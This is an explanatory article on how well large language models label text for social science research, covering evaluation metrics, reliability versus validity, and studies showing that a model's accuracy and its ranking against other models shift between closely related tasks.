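# Why a Language Model That Classifies One Construct Well May Fail at a Closely Related One

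## What is being measured when a language model classifies text?

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, as when a moderator decides whether a post is hate speech or a political scientist marks a speech as for or against a bill. For decades researchers did this by hand, or trained a separate program for each category on thousands of hand-labelled examples. Since 2023 many have used a much quicker method. They write instructions in ordinary language, send them with the text to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and record the category it returns.

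Social scientists took this up quickly. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that mentions of generative AI in published social science articles grew 500 percent between 2023 and 2024, though that count includes every use of the tools, including help with writing. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labelling data. Most often, researchers used the labels directly in the paper's main analysis. For eight of the 50 tasks, they reported no check of any kind.

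Content moderation teams use model labels to decide which posts to remove or send to a human reviewer. AI developers use them to learn what customers do with their products. For OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, automated tools sorted users' messages into categories, and the researchers did not read the messages. Developers also use one model to label another's answers as, for example, evasive or flattering, and then report how often the behaviour occurs.

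### From a construct to a published number

A researcher might want to know what share of a set of tweets contains hate speech. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) estimated this for 3,000 tweets with seven models.

Hate speech is a construct, an abstract concept that researchers want to measure in text but cannot observe directly. To measure it, they need a codebook, a set of rules for deciding what counts as an instance. Under the rules that Reiter and colleagues used, hate speech is language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language gets a separate label, so a tweet whose writer boasts about a new apartment and swears is offensive but not hateful. The researchers' instructions include this example. Many studies don't write a codebook. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues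 examined, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and left the model to interpret it.

The codebook then goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives. Here the prompt contains the definitions, the permitted codes, the order in which to give them, one worked example and the tweet. Without the worked example, the prompt would be zero-shot, meaning that the model classifies from instructions alone.

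The model returns two codes, such as one for "offensive" and one for "not hate speech", and a short program turns them into ones and zeros. This step is sometimes difficult because models refuse some requests and answer others with a paragraph. Only four of the 27 papers in the survey by Desai and colleagues report how the researchers converted replies into categories. One team discarded posts that had set off a content filter. If such filters fire more often on hateful posts, discarding those posts will understate how common hate speech is.

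The last step is to count the tweets labeled 1, divide by 3,000, and publish the percentage. GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6 percent of the tweets as hate speech, and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8 percent. Those figures cover twelve defensible ways of setting up the task (one tweet per prompt or six, the two labels together or separately, with or without a request for a confidence score). Across all 84 pairings of model and set-up, the share ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent for the same tweets.

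To find out which percentage to believe, a researcher needs to score the model against gold labels, which are human labels usually agreed among several annotators. These tweets had 44,900 human ratings, about fifteen each, and Reiter and colleagues compared the models with the majority view. They treat that view as a reference point rather than the truth, because neither hate speech nor offensive language has a single accepted standard.

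### Scoring a model on 100 posts

Suppose annotators label 100 posts and find hate speech in ten. A model labels the same posts and flags twelve. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many posts received each combination of annotator and model labels.

| | Model: hate speech | Model: not hate speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: hate speech | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gold label: not hate speech | 6 | 84 | 90 |
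| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the gold labels, which here is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90 percent. A program that marked every post as "not hate speech" would also have an accuracy of 90 percent, because it would get the 90 harmless posts right and the ten hateful ones wrong. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, uses the same case to warn researchers against using accuracy as the sole measure when one category dominates.

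Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. A moderator who removed everything the model flagged would take down six hateful posts and six harmless ones, and leave four hateful posts up.

The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.60}{0.50 + 0.60} \approx 0.55$$

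A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high score by flagging everything. Doing so would give a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For "not hate speech", the precision is 84/88, the recall is 84/90 and the F1 is 0.94. Averaging this with the F1 of 0.55 for "hate speech" gives a macro-F1 of 74.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The program that never flags anything scores 47.4.

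Cohen's kappa gets at the same weakness from another side, by discounting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the model and the annotators had scattered their labels at random while keeping their totals, both would have chosen "hate speech" for 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2 percent of posts and "not hate speech" for 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2 percent. Chance agreement is the sum, 80.4 percent, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model covers:

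$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The program that never flags anything gets exactly 0.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as the class gets rarer. The share of items that truly belong to a class is its base rate, which is 10 percent in the table and may be far lower on a real platform. If the same model still catches 60 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flags one harmless post in 15, then in a set of 10,000 posts of which 100 are hateful, it flags 60 hateful posts and 660 harmless ones. Precision drops from 50 percent to about 8 percent, while accuracy rises to 93 percent.

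### The same answer and the right answer

All these scores compare a model with people, which is separate from testing the model's reliability. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) uses the textbook definition of reliability, the extent to which a procedure gives the same results on repeated trials, and treats it as a precondition for validity. Validity means that the label captures the construct the researcher wants to measure. A model that marked every tweet containing a swear word as hate speech would be perfectly reliable, but it would measure swearing rather than hate speech.

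Language models tend to be reliable, which makes reliability easy to confuse with validity. When Reiter and colleagues ran the same model three times with the same set-up, the median kappa between runs was 0.91 (in Fleiss' version, which handles more than two sets of labels). It was 0.76 between two different set-ups of the same model and 0.54 between the model and the human majority. All seven models showed that order. Repeat runs alone could not have revealed the lower agreement with humans.

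Agreement with people is only partial evidence of validity, since people can be wrong too. As *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) notes, research with human coders showed long ago that they can agree with one another consistently and still label the wrong thing. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, therefore separate validity from performance, meaning how well a model does the task. They add reliability and sensitivity, with sensitivity meaning whether results hold up when the prompt, the inputs or the model changes.

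A language model's scores can be highly reliable and still have low validity. In the European Commission's public consultation on AI regulation, 348 submissions contained both a free text and answers to survey questions. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model score each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its output). The scores barely changed over five runs, with an intraclass correlation (an index of agreement between repeated ratings, with a maximum of 1) above 0.99. But their correlation with the same respondents' survey answers was 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

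Some of that gap probably comes from the respondents. Business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the survey, so a careful human reader's ratings of those texts might also have differed from the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think the model's scores reflected how prominently a text displayed concern, while the survey measured how strong the concern was. The model may have measured prominence fairly well, but its scores would have been wrong as a measure of strength, even though they were almost perfectly consistent.

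### The early studies

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 framed this debate. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so their scores are out of date.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, took the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and gave them, word for word, to gpt-3.5-turbo and to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The material was 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation. Scored against the research assistants, the model was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. (The scoring used only texts on which two assistants had agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous ones.)

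The accuracy varied a good deal, though. When the model judged whether a text was relevant to the topic, a choice between two labels, its accuracy was 83 percent for tweets by members of the US Congress, 81 percent for news articles and 70 percent for older tweets about content moderation. It was 59 percent for a new sample of content moderation tweets from 2023, partly because the model mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt gave no example of such a tweet. Averaged over the tasks, two runs of the model agreed with each other 91 percent of the time at the default randomness setting and 97 percent at a lower one. The trained assistants agreed with each other 79 percent of the time.

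Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, had a March 2023 version of GPT-4 guess a politician's party from a single tweet and checked its answers against public records instead of human gold labels. On 500 American tweets, half from each party, GPT-4 was right 93.4 percent of the time. The most common answer among three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field was right 86.0 percent of the time. Accuracy is a fair measure here because the two classes were equally common, and macro-F1 was the same. But party membership is a fact, so there was no contested definition for the model to get wrong, and Törnberg cautioned that the result might not generalise to other labelling tasks.

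In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on 25 benchmarks, 20 of which involved classification or similar structured labelling. They compared the models, zero-shot, with smaller classifiers that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task. The models' agreement with people was fair overall. On 8 of the 17 tasks for which the paper gives a kappa, the best model reached between 0.40 and 0.65, and on five agreement was poor. The researchers also examined 50 emotion items on which every model had differed from the gold label, and judged that at least 18 of the gold labels were wrong.

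The fine-tuned classifiers did better on most tasks. The best zero-shot model beat them on five of the 19 tasks that have both scores, and on three of those five the fine-tuned classifier did about as badly as random guessing or worse.

In the study, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 76.0 on stance (whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something) but 6.4 on empathy in online mental health support. Both tasks have three classes. If the classes are equally common, random guessing scores about 33 and always giving the same answer scores 16.7, so 6.4 is strangely low. Replies outside the permitted labels may explain part of it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports a rerun in which a large gap remained, with the best language model on each task reaching 75.8 on stance and 31.4 on empathy.

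A researcher who found that GPT-4 classified stance well, then used it to label empathy without a second check, would have published results close to noise. The two tasks look similar, since each gives the model an English passage, short instructions and three possible answers. But a model that does well on one label may do poorly on another, and the first score can't be used to predict when this will happen. Rothschild and colleagues tell survey researchers to evaluate a model on the specific task at hand, however well it has done on a similar one.

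## How much does one model's accuracy change from task to task?

The gap between stance and empathy that Ziems and colleagues found involves only two tasks, so it could be a fluke. A better test is to give one model many tasks, use the same procedure for each, and measure how much its scores vary. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*. They took 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets used in recent social science articles, and used the original studies' labels as gold labels. GPT-4 had to decide, for example, whether a speech in the US Congress was about immigration, whether a sentence in a party manifesto looked to the past, and whether a post on the social network Gab contained hate speech. When a study had several categories, the researchers made each one a separate yes-or-no question.

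### GPT-4 on 27 tasks

For each task, they wrote a prompt from the original codebook, or from the article's description if they couldn't get the codebook. They ran the prompt on a batch of texts, revised it at most once after looking at the errors, and then scored GPT-4 on held-out texts.

GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.85 and its median F1 was 0.71. Precision and recall were both above 0.7 on eight tasks. On nine tasks, a third of the total, at least one of them was below 0.5, which means that GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases or raised more false alarms than correct flags. On three of those nine, it did both.

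Accuracy did not reflect most of the model's weaknesses, as is common when true cases are a minority (the median base rate here was 24.5 percent). The middle half of the tasks had accuracies between 0.81 and 0.91, and the lowest was 0.67. F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.83 for the middle half, and the lowest was 0.06. On the task with the lowest precision, about 29 of every 30 texts the model flagged were false alarms.

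Scores also varied widely within single datasets. Four of the tasks used the same collection of congressional speeches. One task was to identify speeches about immigration, and the other three were to identify speeches with a pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral tone, respectively. GPT-4's F1 was 0.81 on one of these tasks and 0.26 on another, although the topic, the speakers and the kind of annotator were the same.

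Two of the three researchers published the study as a conference paper, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2025), and also checked whether something other than the task could explain the spread. Revising the prompts usually brought only modest gains. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, made no clear difference on the seven tasks where they tried it. Because OpenAI updates its models from time to time, they ran the same 14 tasks in April and November 2023. F1 rose by 0.022 on average, much less than the gap of 0.55 between two labels for the same speeches.

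Pangakis and Wolken hesitate to say which kinds of task suit GPT-4. It did well on tasks close to summarising, such as identifying whether a manifesto sentence was about the past or the future. It did worse on tasks that required cultural knowledge, such as distinguishing references to national, racial and religious identity, or that required guessing the context of a conversation.

### Why the data had to be private

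All 11 datasets were password-protected or came directly from their authors. This matters because language models learn from enormous quantities of web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web with their gold labels. A model that saw a benchmark during training may partly recall the labels instead of classifying the texts. This problem, called contamination, makes the score overstate how well the model will do on data that nobody has labelled yet. Outsiders can't easily check for it, because the companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data.

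Although the dataset was password-protected, GPT-4 may well have seen some of the tweets and Facebook posts in training. But it could not have learned from the web that an annotator had marked a particular tweet as referring to gender, because those labels were never public. Pangakis and Wolken suggest that this may be why GPT-4 did worse here than in earlier studies, but they had no public version of the same tasks to compare, so the explanation is untested. They cite a 2023 comparison by Li and Flanigan of tasks released before and after models' training data ended, which concluded that contamination was widespread.

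Scores on the 27 tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.97 even though none of the labels were public, so contamination can't explain the spread.

### Rituals and newspapers

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones might have closed the gaps. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' written accounts of life in particular societies. It used 567 excerpts describing rituals in 73 cultures. Experts had coded 115 features of each ritual, such as its purpose and duration, plus six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing in unison. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, labelled the features from the excerpts. A seventh, Perplexity Sonar, received only details such as the ritual's name, culture and source, and searched the web.

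The best mean F1 across the 115 features was 0.41. DeepSeek V3.1 reached it by answering related features together, doing so ten times, and keeping the most common answer. Accuracy varied by feature, much as GPT-4's did. The best models had an F1 above 0.60 on features that ethnographers tend to state outright, such as whether the ritual was a funeral or whether people danced. F1 was below 0.30 on psychological discomfort, level of arousal and the form of the ritual, which a reader has to infer.

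Some of that low average comes from the set-up. The prompts gave short definitions without worked examples, and Goodall and colleagues did not fine-tune any model. Most features were also absent from most rituals, which makes a high F1 hard to get. A program that always chose the most common answer had a mean F1 of 0.02. The texts were also long, with a median of 653 words and a maximum of almost 9,000, and longer excerpts made the models much more likely to report features that weren't there. Pangakis and Wolken found no relation between text length and F1 in their 27 tasks, so length may matter only when texts run to several pages.

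Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, chose three tasks on German online news, each of which they expected to be harder than the last. The tasks were to determine whether a text was political, whether it dealt with a given issue (such as inflation or the invasion of Ukraine), and whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral towards a climate policy or protest movement. The researchers had the texts newly labelled, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The table gives GPT-4o's results. Krippendorff's alpha, in the second column, measures agreement among any number of annotators and, like kappa, discounts chance.

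| Task | Agreement among human coders (alpha) | Texts used for scoring | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political or not | 0.83 | 944, all coders agreed | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Issue present or absent | 0.80 to 0.99 | 2,390, both coders agreed | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Stance on climate policy or protest | 0.54 to 0.62 | 264, majority view | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The stance figure is a macro-F1, equivalent to 74 on the 0-to-100 scale, which is close to the 76.0 that GPT-4 scored on stance in the study by Ziems and colleagues. Stance was one of GPT-4's better tasks in that study, but it is GPT-4o's worst here.

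Puschmann and Meyer attribute the drop to complexity, which probably explains most of it. But they scored the two easier tasks only on texts where all the coders agreed, which removed the hard cases, while the stance test kept paragraphs where the coders disagreed. If they had kept the disputed texts in all three tasks, the gap would probably have been smaller.

### The case that GPT works almost everywhere

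The most optimistic evidence comes from *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026). Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Mokski did the research while he was there, and OpenAI supported the study. The paper also introduces GABRIEL, a free software package that sends researchers' labelling requests to OpenAI's models. These ties are a good reason to look closely at the evidence for each finding, though they don't make the findings wrong.

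Their sample of tasks is far broader than any other in this section. They started from about 317,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and models. They filtered for human-made labels and permissive licences, used a language model to screen the rest, and kept 338 datasets. These yielded 1,141 yes-or-no tasks with up to 200 texts each. Because they used filters to select the tasks, they could not pick ones that made the model look good or bad. GPT-5 had a median accuracy of 0.85 and a median F1 of 0.82.

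Those datasets are public, so the models may have seen the labels during training. Asirvatham and colleagues compared datasets posted before each model's training data ended with datasets posted afterwards. GPT-5's mean accuracy was 0.814 on the earlier ones and 0.806 on the later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Some of the later datasets may have been elsewhere on the web before they reached Hugging Face, though the researchers checked a sample and found little sign of this. The comparison is fairly good evidence that memorised labels did not inflate the average. It is weaker evidence about a few famous benchmarks that many sites have copied, which models are most likely to have memorised.

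The paper's abstract also describes GPT as "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators", but that description rests on a separate test of 23 variables, not on all 1,141 tasks. For each variable, the researchers compared how well GPT-5's ratings correlated with the average human rating with how well a typical human rater's ratings correlated with those of the other raters. GPT-5 did better than the typical rater on 13 variables, worse on three, and about the same on seven.

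However, 21 of those 23 variables come from Varieties of Democracy, a project in which experts rate matters like press freedom for each country and year. For these, GPT-5 received a country, a year and a definition, with no text to read. Its good results show that it knows a lot of political history, which is impressive but is a different skill from classifying a passage. Only two variables, politeness and formality, involved rating a text. On politeness GPT-5's correlation was 0.52, against 0.45 for the typical rater. On formality it was 0.75, against 0.83. That's one win and one loss. (GPT-5 had the lower score on the construct where it beat people, which shows how little a raw score means without a human comparison.)

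### How a good average hides failures

GPT-5's accuracy varied widely across the 1,141 tasks. It was below about 0.71 on a quarter of them and above about 0.95 on another quarter. At the tenth percentile, it was around 0.5 or slightly above, which is roughly what random guessing would achieve if the two answers were equally common. Asirvatham and colleagues state that their results do not guarantee good performance on every task.

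A model can have good median accuracy across tasks and still often fail on at least one of the few tasks a researcher needs. Suppose its accuracy is close to a coin flip on one task in ten, and a study needs five labels. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the five labels is that bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. GPT-4 failed on one in three of its 27 tasks. At that rate, also assuming independence, a study with only three labels has a 70 percent chance of including a failure.

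Better models have raised accuracy on these tasks without narrowing its spread much. The median accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that Gilardi and colleagues tested in 2023, was 0.64, and the middle half of its scores spanned 26 points. GPT-5's median was more than 20 points higher, and the middle half of its scores spanned 23 points. Accuracy on the best tasks is now close to the maximum, so further gains have to come from the weak ones, which should eventually shrink the spread. This may already have begun with models newer than GPT-5.

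Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that comprehensive checking by hand is often unnecessary, but they leave researchers to judge whether a task is similar enough to the ones in the study. This is hard to judge. GPT-4's F1 differed by up to 0.55 across four labels for the same immigration speeches, even though the labels look very similar.

### Is the model wrong, or the gold label?

Some of these failures may come from the datasets, labels or task set-up rather than the models. In the Hugging Face study, a language model worked out which column of each dataset held the labels and how to set up the task, so a low score could reflect a poor dataset or a garbled set-up. In the ritual study, a single expert coded almost all of the 115 features. In the smaller set of six synchronised behaviours, where two people coded every ritual, individual coders failed to mark about half of the behaviours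 that were present. If the single expert was similarly cautious, the models were marked wrong for identifying features that were present.

Pangakis and Wolken had a way to examine this. They trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, on the human labels for each task and tested it on new texts. If the labels had been mostly noise, BERT would have had nothing to learn. With 1,000 training examples, it beat GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. On those tasks, the annotators had applied some consistent rule that GPT-4 did not reproduce from the written instructions. (It could still have been a bad rule, because a classifier also learns any mistakes that the annotators share.)

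### How human disagreement limits a score

When annotators disagree with one another, no set of answers can match them all. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to detect hostile or divisive attacks on out-groups in tweets from seven state-linked influence campaigns. The detector agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.82 on 100 randomly sampled tweets. Three experts then independently labeled 102 tweets chosen to include more cases near the border between divisive and hateful. Pairs of experts agreed at kappas of only 0.37 to 0.50, and all three gave the same answer for 63 percent of the tweets. The same detector's kappa against the experts' majority view was 0.44. Ferrara warns against comparing 0.82 and 0.44 directly because the tweets and the annotators both differed.

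He also ran nineteen models on the 102 tweets, and the best of them reached 0.60 against the majority view. That is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, so human kappa can't be a strict upper limit on a model's score. Some arithmetic shows where the limit does lie. Suppose that every tweet has a right answer, that yes and no are equally common, and that each expert is right 85 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

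$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.745 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.49$$

This is near the top of Ferrara's range. A model that never made a mistake would agree with either expert 85 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.70. On these assumptions, the highest kappa a model can reach against one annotator is the square root of the kappa between two annotators. The majority vote of three such experts is a better target because it is right about 94 percent of the time, and a perfect model would have a kappa of 0.88 against it. Even if the kappa between two experts were only 0.37, a perfect model would have a kappa of about 0.80 against the majority vote.

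By that calculation, disagreement among the experts accounts for only part of the shortfall, since the best model scored 0.60. But the calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Ferrara doubts this for the border cases, where the experts seem to draw the line in different places and each agreed best with a different model. If he's right, a researcher has to choose whose reading to adopt before interpreting a score. Another of his tests fits that view. Two experts sorted contested tweets into identity-based hate, partisan attacks and attacks on states, and their agreement was 0.44. Ferrara also wrote a fixed set of rules for the task, which agreed with one expert at 0.45 and the other at 0.55. On the 47 tweets where the experts agreed, the rules matched them at 0.71.

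Goodall and colleagues also describe human agreement as an approximate ceiling on model performance. Across their six synchronised behaviours, kappa between the coders ranged from 0.25 for general rhythmic movement to 0.92 for singing, and the models tended to score higher where the coders agreed more (a correlation of 0.61). With only six behaviours, a correlation that size could easily be chance. The models were also scored with F1 and the coders with kappa, which are different scales. The singing result is more informative. The coders hardly ever disagreed about singing, but the best model's F1 was only 0.75, so human disagreement can't explain the model's shortfall.

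The original studies reported how well their coders agreed on 21 of the 27 GPT-4 tasks. GPT-4 did badly on tasks with low agreement and generally did better on those with moderate or high agreement. Among tasks with at least moderate agreement, however, the level of agreement did very little to predict how well GPT-4 would do.

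## Does the same model lead on every task?

Most researchers also have to choose between models. If models ranked in the same order on every task, the choice would be simple, because the top model on any good benchmark would be the best one for every task. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether the order stays the same, using 19 language models that included members of the GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model labelled 7,977 items from 18 of the classification tasks that Ziems and colleagues assembled.

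Every model received the same zero-shot prompts, with one added line asking how confident it was. The settings differed slightly. For example, the OpenAI and Gemini models ran at low reasoning effort, while the researchers switched reasoning off for Kimi K2.6. Scores are macro-F1 on a 0-to-100 scale.

Six of the 19 models came first on at least one task.

| Model | Tasks it led, with its lead over the runner-up in points |
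|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | persuasion in single messages (3.6), ideology of documents (2.9), stance (1.5), discourse acts (0.7), figurative language (0.5), change in word meaning (0.2), Indian English dialect (0.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | emotion (5.4), implicit hate (2.6), power (1.4), film character types (0.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | persuasion in conversations (1.3), politeness (0.9), empathy (0.8) |
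| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ideology of sentences (0.3), misinformation (0.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | humour (1.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | toxicity (0.6) |

None of the other 13 models came first on any task, including Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the 19. The table leaves out decision models, a newer kind of system that picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. One of these, Jev, scored 64.0 on dialect, higher than every language model.

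### How much a lead is worth

Ten of the 18 leads are smaller than one point, and only one is larger than four. No task has more than 500 items; dialect has 266 and the film character task has 114. With so few items, a model can come first by chance.

A paired bootstrap estimates how large this effect could be. A program draws a sample of items from the test set, with repeats allowed, and scores two models on it. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences. Ibrahim and Zaki published these ranges for Jev against each language model, and most extend three to six points either side of the estimate. They didn't publish ranges for language models against each other, but those are probably about as wide. A lead of less than about four points is therefore best read as a tie, and only Opus 5's lead on emotion is larger than that.

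Even Opus 5's lead on emotion depends on the set-up. When the researchers ran Gemini 3.8 Flash again with its answers restricted to the permitted labels, its emotion score rose from 56.5 to 60.3, which cut Opus 5's lead from 5.4 points to 1.6. On film character types, Gemini's score rose from 24.3 to 35.8, well above Opus 5's 26.2. The restriction made little difference on most other tasks. Opus 5 might have gained too, but only Gemini had a second run.

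Six different winners are weak evidence that the best model changes from task to task, because chance would also spread the wins among several models of nearly equal ability. Large reversals, where one model clearly beats another on one task and clearly loses to it on a different task, are better evidence.

The choice of score can also change which model leads. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models released in 2024 or 2025 on four political science tasks, using the same hardware, prompt templates and compression level for every model. A different model had the highest F1 on each task, and the list of leaders was different under Cohen's kappa.

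| Task | Highest F1 | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a proposal in EU ministers' debates, on a five-point scale | Llama 3.1 (43.4) | GPT OSS (0.285) |
| How near or distant a speech makes climate impacts seem | Qwen 3 (72.0) | DeepSeek R1 (0.643) |
| Whether a news story is positive or negative about the US economy | DeepSeek R1 (73.5) | DeepSeek R1 (0.471) |
| Topic of a speech in New Zealand's parliament, from eight options | GPT OSS (35.9) | Qwen 3 (0.394) |

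On climate impacts, DeepSeek R1 has the highest kappa of the six models and the lowest F1. The economic task suggests how this can happen. All six models had an accuracy between 72 and 74 percent on that task, but their F1 scores ranged from 36.5 to 73.5. The most likely explanation is that some models occasionally replied with something other than "positive" or "negative", and the scoring program treated each such reply as an extra class with an F1 of zero. Macro-F1 averages over classes, so two extra classes would cut a score of 73 to 36.5, which is what Qwen 2.5 got. One extra class would cut it to about 49, and Llama 3.1 got 48.8.

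Three of the four F1 leads are also 2.1 points or less, and they come from single runs without confidence intervals. Still, no model led on all four tasks by either measure. McLaren and colleagues expect their rankings to go out of date as new models appear, but they expect their advice to test candidate models on the task itself to remain valid.

### Reversals on closely related labels

The most important case for a researcher is two tasks with similar labels. In two tasks from the September 2026 comparison, models label political ideology with one of three possible answers, but one task uses single sentences and the other uses whole news articles. DeepSeek V3.2 beat Opus 5 by 63.6 to 60.4 on sentences but lost by 64.3 to 79.3 on articles.

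The 3.2-point gap on sentences could be chance, but the 15-point gap on articles is too large for that. The two models seem to have tied on sentences, while Opus 5 was much better on articles. A researcher who had compared them on sentences and picked DeepSeek would have lost 15 points on articles.

The other models' scores suggest why the sentence test was a poor guide. Eighteen of the 19 models scored between 58.3 and 65.3 on sentences, so the test hardly separated strong models from weak ones. Scores on articles ranged from 46.0 to 82.6. Even a classifier that Ziems and colleagues had fine-tuned on each task scored only 64.8 on sentences, compared with 85.1 on articles, so many single sentences probably don't contain enough evidence to determine the writer's ideology. Articles contain more evidence, and stronger models can use it.

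The two persuasion tasks show a firmer reversal. GPT-OSS 120B beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 7.9 points on single messages (55.1 to 47.2) but trailed it by 11 points on conversations (40.6 to 51.6). Both gaps are larger than the usual margin of error. Although both tasks are called "persuasion," one has seven answer options and the other has two. A label in a table of results may therefore refer to a different task from the one a researcher has in mind.

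GPT-OSS 120B also shows that a good result on one task can mislead. It came second of the 19 models on stance, with 74.3, but last on humour, persuasion in conversations and power. Humour and conversational persuasion each have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50, but GPT-OSS scored 43.3 and 40.6. Missing answers don't explain these low scores, because the model gave a valid label for all but one item across the two tasks.

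AI developers have a similar problem when they use one model to grade another's answers, since fluency, relevance and safety are constructs too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on these model judges, cites studies in which judges' agreement with human ratings varied greatly between tasks, and evidence that judges mix up related qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge that agrees with people on one of these qualities could therefore be partly measuring the other.

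Differences between prompts make it harder still to say which judge is best. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers tested judges on fluency with SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The human annotators had compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. One paper wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale of 1 to 3. Another used the original definition but described the lowest score as "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. The third gave no definition, and asked the judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to give a score from 1 to 10. If one of these judges agrees with people more than another does, the prompt may be the cause rather than the model.

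### Measuring the interaction

A statistical model can separate how good a model is in general from how well it suits a task. It splits each score into four parts:

$$\text{score}_{m,t} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_t + \gamma_{m,t}$$

Here μ is the grand mean, the average of all the scores. The model effect α is how far a model's average lies above or below the grand mean, and the task effect β is the same difference for a task. The remainder, γ, is the model-by-task interaction. If every γ were zero, the same model would lead on every task by the same margin.

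Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 make a clear example, because they come from the same developer and bear the same version number.

| | Humour | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 69.3 | 47.6 | 58.45 |
| Opus 5 | 60.4 | 61.9 | 61.15 |
| Average | 64.85 | 54.75 | 59.80 |

Sonnet 5's average is 1.35 points below the grand mean of 59.80, and the average humour score is 5.05 points above it. With no interaction between model and task, Sonnet 5 would score 59.80 − 1.35 + 5.05 = 63.50 on humour. It scored 69.3, so the interaction is 5.80 points, more than four times the 1.35-point model effect. In a two-by-two table, all four interactions have the same size and differ only in sign. Opus 5 has the higher average across the two tasks, but Sonnet 5 is better for labelling humour.

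These four scores were chosen because they cross so neatly, so they don't show how large interactions usually are. A more dramatic pair can also be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Opus 5 on stance by 70.5 to 65.5 but lost by 32.5 to 59.7 on implicit hate, a task that sorts veiled hate speech into six types. The interaction is 8.05 points, compared with a model effect of 5.55, and this looks like a big difference in aptitude.

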